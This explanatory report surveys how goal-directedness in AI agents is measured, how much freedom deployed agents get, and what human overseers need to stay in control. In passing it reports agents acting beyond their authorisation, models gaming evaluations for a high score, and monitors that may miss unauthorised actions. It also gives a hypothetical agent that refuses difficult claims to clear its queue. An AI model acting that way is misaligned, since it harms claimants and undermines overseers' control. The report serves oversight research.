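A mouse with a poor sense of smell might try as hard as it can and still find the cheese only 80% of the time. MEG would give it 0.19, the same as a mouse with a perfect sense of smell that often doesn't bother. Everitt and colleagues separate the two by defining goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities towards a given goal. They compare what an agent achieves with what it could achieve if it used its relevant capabilities in full:

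GD = (actual return − random return) / (full-capability return − random return)

The return is the agent's total reward on the task. Suppose an agent achieves a return of 14, random choices would achieve 10, and full use of the agent's capabilities would achieve 18:

GD = (14 − 10) / (18 − 10) = 0.5

The agent achieves half of the improvement over chance that it is capable of. A weaker agent that could reach 14 at best would score 1 for the same result. A negative score means the agent did worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the evaluator underestimated its capabilities.

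The full-capability return is the hard part to measure because nobody can observe it directly. Everitt and colleagues estimated it by breaking tasks in a simulated world of blocks into subtasks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block any number of times, but every reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. One of the main tasks is to build the highest possible two-block tower from three, four or five blocks. The matching subtask is to estimate the height of one block.

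The researchers recorded each model's errors on the subtask. They then ran 10,000 simulations of an agent that estimated every block's height with errors of that size and stacked the two that seemed tallest. The average height of those towers was the full-capability return. The random return came from towers of two randomly chosen blocks.

If two blocks are 10 cm and 9.5 cm high, a model that measures each once will rank them wrongly about 36% of the time. Measuring each block nine times reduces the error rate to about 14%.

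Another task was to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible, which tests how hard a model thinks. A third version also required the model to build the towers, while the environment sometimes replaced its action with a random one or showed it an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The final task combined all of this, but the model wasn't told the blocks' heights.

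In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku), OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo) and Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash). They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask, using a different random seed each time. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on some tasks their scores were so near 1 that they may have been using their capabilities fully.

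All the models took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and remarked that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead and built a suboptimal pair of towers. The researchers found that the longer text of the larger tasks did not explain the decline.

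The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. This order differed from their ranking by performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were excellent at building a specified set of towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the tower task, but they remained far below what it would achieve by fully using its capabilities.

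A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks goals, because the score covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained their models to be brief and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block nine times. The method also assumes that small subtasks demand less goal-directedness than large tasks. If a model doesn't fully use its capabilities on the subtasks either, the researchers will underestimate those capabilities and overestimate its goal-directedness.

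The scores are also out of date, because the eight models are several generations old and nobody appears to have published the same test on newer ones. Everitt and colleagues did try reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they act, but these often invented the environment's responses. More recent evidence suggests that the failure persists, though it doesn't include a comparable score. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) lists ways tool-using agents lose track of a goal. They may skip verification or rely on a partial result, much like the models that measured each block once. A local obstacle can also displace a higher-level goal that the model had at first represented correctly.

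An AI that reads bank statements carefully when that is its only task may skim them when it also has to decide the claim, so the benefits office should test it on the whole job.

### Goals inside the model

Even a perfect record of an agent's behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this for agents that act on an internal model of the world. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly what each one does for its usual patients. Its developers now want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two world models fit all the existing data equally well, but the expected utilities of the treatments for the new patients are 0.2 and 0.8 in one model and 0.8 and 0.4 in the other. The AI would therefore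 choose a different treatment depending on which model it uses, and an observer who has seen only its past choices can't tell which one that is.

Researchers have therefore begun to examine activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from the activations. In February 2026, Arghal, Chen and colleagues combined probes with behavioural tests in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, text maps of grids and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

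The model's moves became less accurate on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the map. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

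They then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. The better type of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, and its estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were off by less than two steps on average. The researchers could then judge the model's moves against the map it appeared to be using. Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real map, 57.9% were right on the decoded one. Some apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been sensible moves based on a mistaken map.

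Three things weaken this evidence. The real map accounted for about 87% of the model's moves on average, more than the decoded map did. With only four possible moves, some mistaken ones will match an inaccurate map by chance. Arghal and colleagues improved the match by allowing several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

The probes could also decode some of the model's plans. Before the model reasoned, a probe identified its next move 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After the model reasoned, this rose to 66.5%, while the accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75% to 60%. Information about the next move seems to have displaced information about the surroundings. But editing the activations changed the model's choices only when the researchers edited all the layers at once and at certain positions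 in the text. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so the study doesn't establish that these representations cause the behaviour.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, provide stronger causal evidence. They define a goal as a state that forms before an action, lasts while the action is under way, and can be carried out by different means. They studied Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct as it wrote programs with several steps, such as checking a list for palindromes. They identified 122 attention heads (components that gather information from earlier text) whose output encodes the next step. They could obtain a correct description of the step from that output more than 90% of the time, three tokens (small units of text) before the model began to write it.

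The researchers then copied the encoding from a Python program into an unfinished C++ program. The model usually carried out the same step in C++ with different code, and did so about 87% of the time when the encoding came from that same early point. These rates are somewhat generous because the language model that judged the matches gave credit for partial ones. The model also doesn't rely on these heads alone, since its performance stayed largely intact when the researchers blocked all 122 from attending to the task. Performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250 heads.

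The encoding also persisted while the model wrote each step. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the goal in the prompt and comparing it with the work done so far, rather than carrying the goal forward. Their results show that a language model can represent a step in someone else's instructions and act on it, but they don't show whether it has any aims that nobody gave it.

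### Does the goal depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no method can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their best argument is that the same behaviour can fit several goals, some more specific than others. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger. An observer can always add another condition to the goal, and the mouse's behaviour so far will often fit the goal with or without it. The benefits AI might similarly be aiming to decide claims correctly or to imitate past caseworkers, and no test can separate these goals if both lead to the same decision on every claim in it. The same ambiguity arises when a model cheats in an evaluation, since it may be pursuing a high score very effectively while ignoring the task its developers intended.

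Goals and beliefs are harder to infer in language models than in animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that we can make reasonable guesses about an animal's drives, such as feeding and fleeing, and use them to work out what it believes. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other cases are less damaging. In one, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Random movement is then as good as any other, so they argue that it can't be distinguished from pursuing the goal. But MEG is zero in this case because the goal doesn't help to predict the mouse's moves, and zero is a reasonable score when behaviour provides no evidence either way.

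The example of two mice shows a more serious problem. Each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, and as they reason about each other, the calculation quickly becomes intractable. MEG treats everything outside the agent as an environment with fixed rules. A reviewer who learns to distrust an AI, or an AI that adapts to its reviewer, does not fit that description well.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that probes can find goals, because different systems can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. This is good evidence against a goal detector that works on any network, but much weaker evidence against the work of Sen Sharma and colleagues, who looked for goals in a single model's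 activations and tested what happened when they changed those activations.

A probe may also detect something other than goals. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained a classifier on the activations of LLaMA-2-7B to distinguish versions fine-tuned with feedback on one token per text from those given feedback on every token. Feedback on one token is meant to resemble learning from rare rewards, which favours far-sighted behaviour. The classifier also worked on a second dataset, but it may have learned only to recognise the two styles of training.

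*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) raises a more general version of the objection. Before deciding whether something is an agent, an observer has to choose where the agent ends and its environment begins, which variables count as causes, what counts as pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. The paper calls these choices a reference frame and describes them as arbitrary. Choosing the boundary between agent and environment is a practical problem for language models. A goal that Qwen keeps rereading in the prompt is inside the agent only if the observer counts the prompt as part of the agent.

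*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. It proposes three ordered classes of information processing and argues that only systems capable of the highest can have agency. Even if that is right, a necessary condition can only rule systems out and can't show how strongly a system pursues a particular goal.

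The best reply is that the observer chooses the frame but not the result. Speed is also relative to a frame, and it can still be measured. Once an evaluator has fixed the goal, the options and the test cases, a mouse that moves at random scores zero for seeking cheese, whatever the evaluator hoped to find. Two evaluators who use the same frame will get the same score, and they can compare agents or track one agent over time. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools in this way, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the methods only where they fit.

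This reply is convincing for comparisons within a frame, but it doesn't justify saying that an AI "has" a certain goal when several descriptions fit equally well. An evaluator can narrow the choice by testing cases in which the candidate goals would lead to different actions. For instance, the benefits office could give the AI claims that past caseworkers habitually got wrong.

### Does a thermostat score highly?

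Suppose a thermostat switches the heating on whenever the room is colder than its setting and off whenever it is warmer. It always picks the better option for keeping the room near that setting, so its MEG for that goal is 0.69 nats per decision, the maximum, compared with 0.37 for the benefits AI. The thermostat also does as well as its sensor and switch allow, so its capability-adjusted score is 1, which is higher than the scores of most of the language models in the block-stacking experiment.

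Some researchers accept that thermostats belong on the scale. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) argues that a theory of agency should explain in what sense even a thermostat behaves like an agent, whether or not it lacks something important. *Agents and Devices* (2018) compares the length of a system's mechanical description with the length of a description in terms of goals. By this standard, a goal is worth ascribing when the second is much simpler. A thermostat's two descriptions, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting", are about equally simple, so treating it as an agent gains nothing. For the part of the Go program AlphaGo that selects moves, a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short.

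Others add a requirement that a thermostat does not meet. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires a system to appraise the significance of what it perceives, whereas a thermostat only compares the temperature with its setting. *Discovering Agents* (2022) requires a system to adapt when its actions start to have different consequences. If someone changed how the heater responds, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. The thermostat therefore counts as an agent only in combination with its design process. The same is generally true of a policy that a developer has trained by trial and error and then frozen.

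The adaptation requirement suggests a useful test for language models, which can respond to new information even when their weights are frozen. The benefits office could tell its AI that the code for "refuse" now triggers a payment and the code for "approve" now blocks one. An AI that steers towards correct decisions should swap the codes. One that has only learned which code usually goes with which kind of file will keep using them as before, which would give the office reason to doubt its score of 0.37.

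Both formulas score how closely behaviour follows a goal that the evaluator supplies. A high score is therefore not a measure of intelligence, autonomy or danger. Agency also includes the capacity to form an aim, which neither formula measures and which a thermostat lacks, since it does not choose its setting.

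## How much freedom do agents have in actual use?

Measures such as time horizons show what an agent could do, but only records of use can show how much freedom it has in practice. People give an agent freedom when they set its permissions, skip approvals or choose not to interrupt it. Sometimes an agent also acts beyond what anyone has allowed. The companies that build agents hold most of the records, so most published figures come from a company measuring its own product or staff.

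### Anthropic's usage study

Anthropic's study of February 2026 combined two sets of records. The first came from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, and covered whole sessions, so the researchers could see how long the agent worked and when its user stepped in. The second came from Anthropic's public interface, which other companies use to build their own agents. It covered thousands of customers, but Anthropic couldn't reliably link the requests into sessions, so it took a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading most of the data, so they used Claude to rate how complex each task was, how risky each action was and whether a person was involved.

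The researchers timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by its user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests the fall may be because the number of users doubled after January and people came back from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

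Claude Code asks its user to approve each action unless the user turns on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

The auto-approval rate probably understates how much freedom new users give agents. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading gives the agent almost as much freedom as someone who has switched the requests off, but only the latter counts towards the rate.

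Newer features also change what an approval means. In Plan Mode, Claude Code shows its user a whole plan to edit and approve before the work starts, so one careful approval can replace dozens of hurried ones. Claude Code's later "auto mode" replaces constant human approval. The programmer Simon Willison thinks this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that auto mode would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases.

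On the public interface, people were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of calls for highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because Claude, which judged the calls, sometimes saw involvement where there was none. When Anthropic's researchers checked some of the judgements, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved. So about a third or more of the complex calls ran without a person, unless the customer had a reviewer whom Anthropic couldn't see. People may be less involved in complex tasks because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom.

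Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but the share of jobs that include an irreversible call could be much higher. Suppose the invented benefits office lets an agent collect records, decide claims and send the decision letters. If the agent makes 125 tool calls per claim and only the last one, which sends the letter, is irreversible, then 0.8% of its calls are irreversible but every claim includes one. The sample also gives more weight to jobs with many calls, such as software work, which made up nearly half of it.

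Anthropic also had Claude score the risk and autonomy of each call from 1 to 10, and averaged the scores within each group of similar actions. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and suspects many of the riskiest actions were security tests.

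### Do more interruptions mean closer monitoring?

Anthropic interprets the two trends in Claude Code as a change in users' strategy as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic takes the rising interruption rate as a sign of "some form of active monitoring".

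This is plausible, and it counts against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention. But the rate could rise for other reasons. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. They may also give the agent longer jobs. A user who interrupts once in a session of 20 short turns has a rate of 5%. If the same user later interrupts once in 11 longer turns, the rate is 9%, although there is still only one interruption per session.

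The comparison may also involve different kinds of people. The approval and interruption figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have supervised agents differently from the start. To show that experience changes people's behaviour, Anthropic would need to follow the same users over time.

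Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by apparent cause, and Anthropic published the most common causes.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
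| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they had asked for | 5% |

The 32% group is the only one that clearly includes users who noticed a mistake, and it also includes users who had left something out of their request. Three of the other reasons, which total 19%, were that users had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or changed their minds. These users were directing the work but not necessarily checking it.

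Even a rate that counted only corrections wouldn't show whether users stopped the right actions. Suppose two caseworkers each supervise the benefits agent for 100 turns, and in 10 of those turns it is about to request records that it has no right to see. The first caseworker interrupts nine times and stops eight of the 10 requests. The second also interrupts nine times but stops only one request, and uses the other eight interruptions to correct the wording of letters. Both have an interruption rate of 9%, so the office can't tell them apart without knowing which turns should have been interrupted.

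Claude's own stops also limit its freedom. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic sees this as a sign that the model is somewhat aware of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Not all of the stops are restraint, since an agent that asks for a password may be unable to continue without one.

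### Could agents handle more freedom?

Anthropic argues that its models can handle more freedom than people give them, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". It bases this partly on a comparison between Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours and the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code, which lasted about 42 minutes.

But a horizon measures how long a task takes a person, whereas a turn's length measures how long the agent runs. If the agent works about seven times as fast as a person, it can finish a five-hour task in roughly 42 minutes, which would explain the gap. A job can also take several turns.

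The same figures could support the opposite conclusion. The model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, so people who hand it five-hour tasks and expect it to succeed four times out of five are giving it too much freedom.

The second part of the argument is that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. If capability alone determined how long an agent worked, turns should have lengthened suddenly whenever a better model came out. The smooth growth suggests that something else was involved, such as growing trust, more ambitious tasks or improvements to the product. But it doesn't show that the older models could have worked well for longer, because some of the product improvements may have made the longer turns possible.

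Anthropic's internal data is more relevant because it includes results. From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 with no obvious loss of quality, as the success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled. But the success rate covers only those tasks, and Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. The models may also have improved over those months, so staff could have been responding to new capabilities rather than catching up with what the models could already do. A better test would give agents different amounts of freedom on comparable tasks and compare the results, including how serious the mistakes were.

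It is also unclear how far the findings extend beyond Claude Code. Programmers can run a piece of software to see whether it works, whereas checking a legal or medical decision may take as much expertise as making it. People also delegate differently depending on how they reach the model. In 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of business uses of its API were automation, in which people hand over a task instead of working through it with the model, compared with about 50% of uses on its chat service.

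Most later research has also studied Claude Code. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. That is fewer than two sessions per person on average, so the sample is better suited to comparing users than to tracking how one person's supervision changes. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, combines Claude Code records with productivity measures from GitHub. This work comes from outside the AI laboratories, but it can't show whether people supervise other companies' agents in the same way.

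Other evidence is less direct. Anthropic cites a survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues (2025), who found that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by people. It also cites Sarkar (2025), who found that experienced developers are more likely to accept agent-written code. That finding is consistent with the rise in auto-approval, but accepting finished code is a different decision from letting an agent act without asking.

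### How much of their own research do laboratories delegate?

AI companies also use agents to build new AI systems, and in September 2026 two of them published figures on how much of this work they delegate to agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research and development Claude performs, a measure the company calls its R&D Automation Index.

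The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

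Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its July 2026 work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method.

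Using a separate evaluator doesn't remove that risk, because two copies of similar models may misjudge a task in the same way. The placement of the boundary between levels also affects the result. In August, more than 64% of the work was at AL3, the level just below "leads". If many tasks were already close to the boundary in February, a modest change in how people worked could have moved a quarter of the total across it. Having people independently grade a sample of tasks would show how much the result depends on Claude's judgement.

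METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a partial outside check, based on about 11 weeks of examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers remain in control and that much of the acceleration comes from researchers using AI as an assistant. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

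These findings are consistent with an index that shows no work at AL5, but they don't confirm the 26%, because METR was studying how much AI speeds up progress. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's reasoning. Still, a company's own account doesn't necessarily exaggerate. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged Anthropic's public risk report from August to have understated the acceleration overall.

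OpenAI used an AI classifier to measure how often its researchers stepped in during their sessions with coding agents, counting only tasks whose outcome it could establish. Over six months, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A researcher may step in to rescue a failing task or to state a preference about one that is going well, so the figure measures how much freedom the agents had, but only loosely how many tasks would have failed without help.

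It also doesn't contradict Anthropic's index, because a task can count as AI-led while a person supervises it. The same task could be AI-led under Anthropic's definition and include an intervention under OpenAI's.

OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At that ratio, researchers who did nothing but watch their agents would have had only about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. The ratio measures running time and doesn't show how much control agents had over the research. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI says that people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

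### Freedom that agents take

Permission settings record what people meant to allow, but in 2026 agents sometimes acted beyond their authorisation. To measure how much freedom an agent has, an evaluator therefore has to compare its permission settings with what it did.

Incident reports provide some of that evidence. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, and it disclosed six. Six reports can show what kinds of freedom agents take, but measuring how often they take it would also require the number of unreported cases and the total amount of agent activity.

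About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, Mint reports, and an automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 in the month. A separate system examined actions afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Only about 50 of the most serious cases a week reached a person, roughly one for every 2,000 flagged transcripts.

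How much freedom agents took depends on how many unauthorised actions the monitor missed. The block rate doesn't measure this, because it covers only the actions that agents were stopped from carrying out. Anthropic would see a low block rate if its agents rarely overstepped, but also if they often overstepped in ways the monitor couldn't detect.

Auditors could look for missed violations in a random sample of the decisions that the monitor allowed, but the sample would need to be very large. If they checked 10,000 decisions and found no violations, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000. In a month with a billion decisions, there could still be up to about 300,000 violations.

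## What does a human overseer need in order to be in control?

To be in control, an overseer needs more than restrictions on the agent's freedom. Researchers have proposed conditions that the overseer has to meet, and lawmakers have written tests that only partly match those conditions.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they have epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions.

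Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. The reviewer in the invented benefits office needs to know what the AI read, where it tends to go wrong and what happens after an override, but not how its model works. The reviewer lacks this access if the screen shows the AI's summary of a claim but not the payslips behind it, because the summary would look consistent even if the AI had mistaken a yearly salary for a monthly one. An inspector could check the access logs to see whether reviewers open the original documents, and work out how much time they have. If a file takes 12 minutes to read and the office expects a reviewer to clear 1,000 claims in a 40-hour week, the reviewer has only 2.4 minutes per claim, and better training won't make up the difference.

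Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much an overseer needs depends on the setting. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while staff using a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its output and report problems to the provider. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the overseer influence. In the benefits office, for example, a nightly update might restore the AI's recommendation after the reviewer has overturned it. The office can detect this by checking whether claimants are paid after the reviewer overturns a refusal. If the reviewer overturns 30 refusals but only 18 of those claimants receive any money, the override works 60% of the time.

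An overseer with self-control can choose any available course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion or the job itself can remove this ability. Sterz and colleagues give the example of monitoring self-driving vehicles, which may be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The benefits reviewer might confirm 200 correct recommendations in a row, stop paying attention, and then confirm a wrong one despite having the contrary evidence on the screen and a working override. A likely sign of lapsed attention is that reviewers correct fewer errors late in a shift than early on. Before comparing early and late hours, the office should assign claims to hours at random, in case harder claims tend to arrive in the afternoon.

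Overseers with fitting intentions want to reduce risks and give proper weight to other people's interests. A conflict of roles can undermine this. If the benefits office judges its reviewer by how much money they save, the reviewer may notice wrong refusals and not correct them. An inspector can't observe intentions, but can check the reviewer's targets and which errors they correct. In the office's figures, the reviewer corrected wrong refusals and wrong approvals at fairly similar rates, 20 of 60 and 10 of 40. A reviewer who corrected only 5 of the wrong refusals but 30 of the wrong approvals would look suspicious. Wrong approvals might just be easier to spot, however, so the office should give the same claims to reviewers who have no savings target and compare the results.

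Paperwork can also weaken an overseer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues suggest that accountability may encourage overseers to pay attention, but that someone who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand. A rule that requires reasons only for overturning the AI therefore pushes reviewers towards agreeing with it. Requiring reasons for every refusal, whether the AI or the reviewer proposed it, avoids this problem.

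Sterz and colleagues say the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so they summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A reviewer who could have corrected a wrong refusal but didn't care is responsible for it, but a reviewer whose correction was reversed by the nightly update is not.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague in their conditions, because different settings need different amounts of knowledge and power. This makes the account hard to test. Whenever a reviewer misses an error, someone can say afterwards that the reviewer must have lacked epistemic access. To avoid this circular reasoning, an evaluator should assess the conditions first and then check whether reviewers who meet them prevent more harm than those who don't.

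### Judging oversight by the harm it prevents

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make harm the standard. They assess oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm from the AI system. This can happen in three increasingly demanding ways:

- **Handover:** the human takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The benefits AI might pass on any claim that involves foreign income.
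- **Error detection:** the human finds inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. This is harder because the AI may present a wrong refusal in the same way as a correct one.
- **Synergy:** the human corrects the AI's errors and trusts it when it is right, up to the point where the two together do better than either alone.

Likelihood and severity can move in opposite directions. The benefits reviewer reversed 20 wrong refusals but also overturned 10 correct approvals, so the number of entitled people who were refused fell from 60 to 50. Suppose the 20 were each owed £300 a month and the 10 were each owed £700. The review would then restore £6,000 a month and take away £7,000, so entitled claimants would lose £1,000 a month more in total than without the reviewer, even though fewer of them were refused.

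Gaube and colleagues also divide monitoring into three parts, which helps to locate a failure of epistemic access. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. A payslip that is missing, one that the reviewer overlooks on page 40 of a file and one that the reviewer misreads all lead to the same wrong decision, but the office would need to change its software in the first case, its screen layout in the second and its training in the third.

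One reviewer can't do all the oversight, so Gaube and colleagues describe at least three layers. Real-time overseers correct individual outputs. Systemic overseers look for patterns across many cases and can redesign or retrain the system. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. An analyst with a month of data might notice that an AI refuses one group of benefits claimants too often, even if a reviewer who sees a few dozen claims a day never does. Gaube and colleagues add that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems of many interacting agents, which might need guardrails before deployment.

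Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, the template revealed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This is evidence that it helps people find gaps in a plan. They didn't measure whether it reduces harm, which would require estimating the harm that would have occurred without the overseers.

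### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, treat control as a property of the whole arrangement of people, machines and institutions. They developed their account for the debate about autonomous weapons and set two necessary conditions for control, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that someone knows a fact only if their belief would have been different had the fact been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a classifier that told wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow in the background. It worked well on those photographs, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

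The benefits AI might similarly refuse everyone who has no payslips. Most of these claimants may be ineligible, but someone who has just become self-employed also has no payslips and may be entitled to the money. To test for tracking, an inspector could add other proof of entitlement to a refused file and see whether the recommendation changes.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the engineers who built the benefits AI know that it misreads self-employed income, but think that checking is the office's job. The office manager accepts responsibility for every decision, but believes that the AI reads all income correctly. Neither the engineers nor the manager meet both parts of the condition,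 so nobody is properly in control. An inspector could discover this by interviewing the engineers and the manager separately.

This account differs from the four conditions in what it requires of the person closest to the decision. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that control here depends less on a causal link between person and machine than on how well the machine's behaviour fits the person's reasons. The reasons can belong to designers or lawmakers. A benefits AI could be under meaningful human control without anyone reviewing each case, if it faithfully applied the law and a manager understood the AI and was accountable for it. Control does not guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, and is therefore culpable.

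The account has to specify which reasons count. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a distinction by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio between proximal reasons, such as an intention to send a particular draft, and distal reasons, which are further from the action. A system can track proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to track distal ones. For example, an agent told to clear today's queue of claims might do so by refusing all the difficult ones, although the office's broader aim is to pay valid claims.

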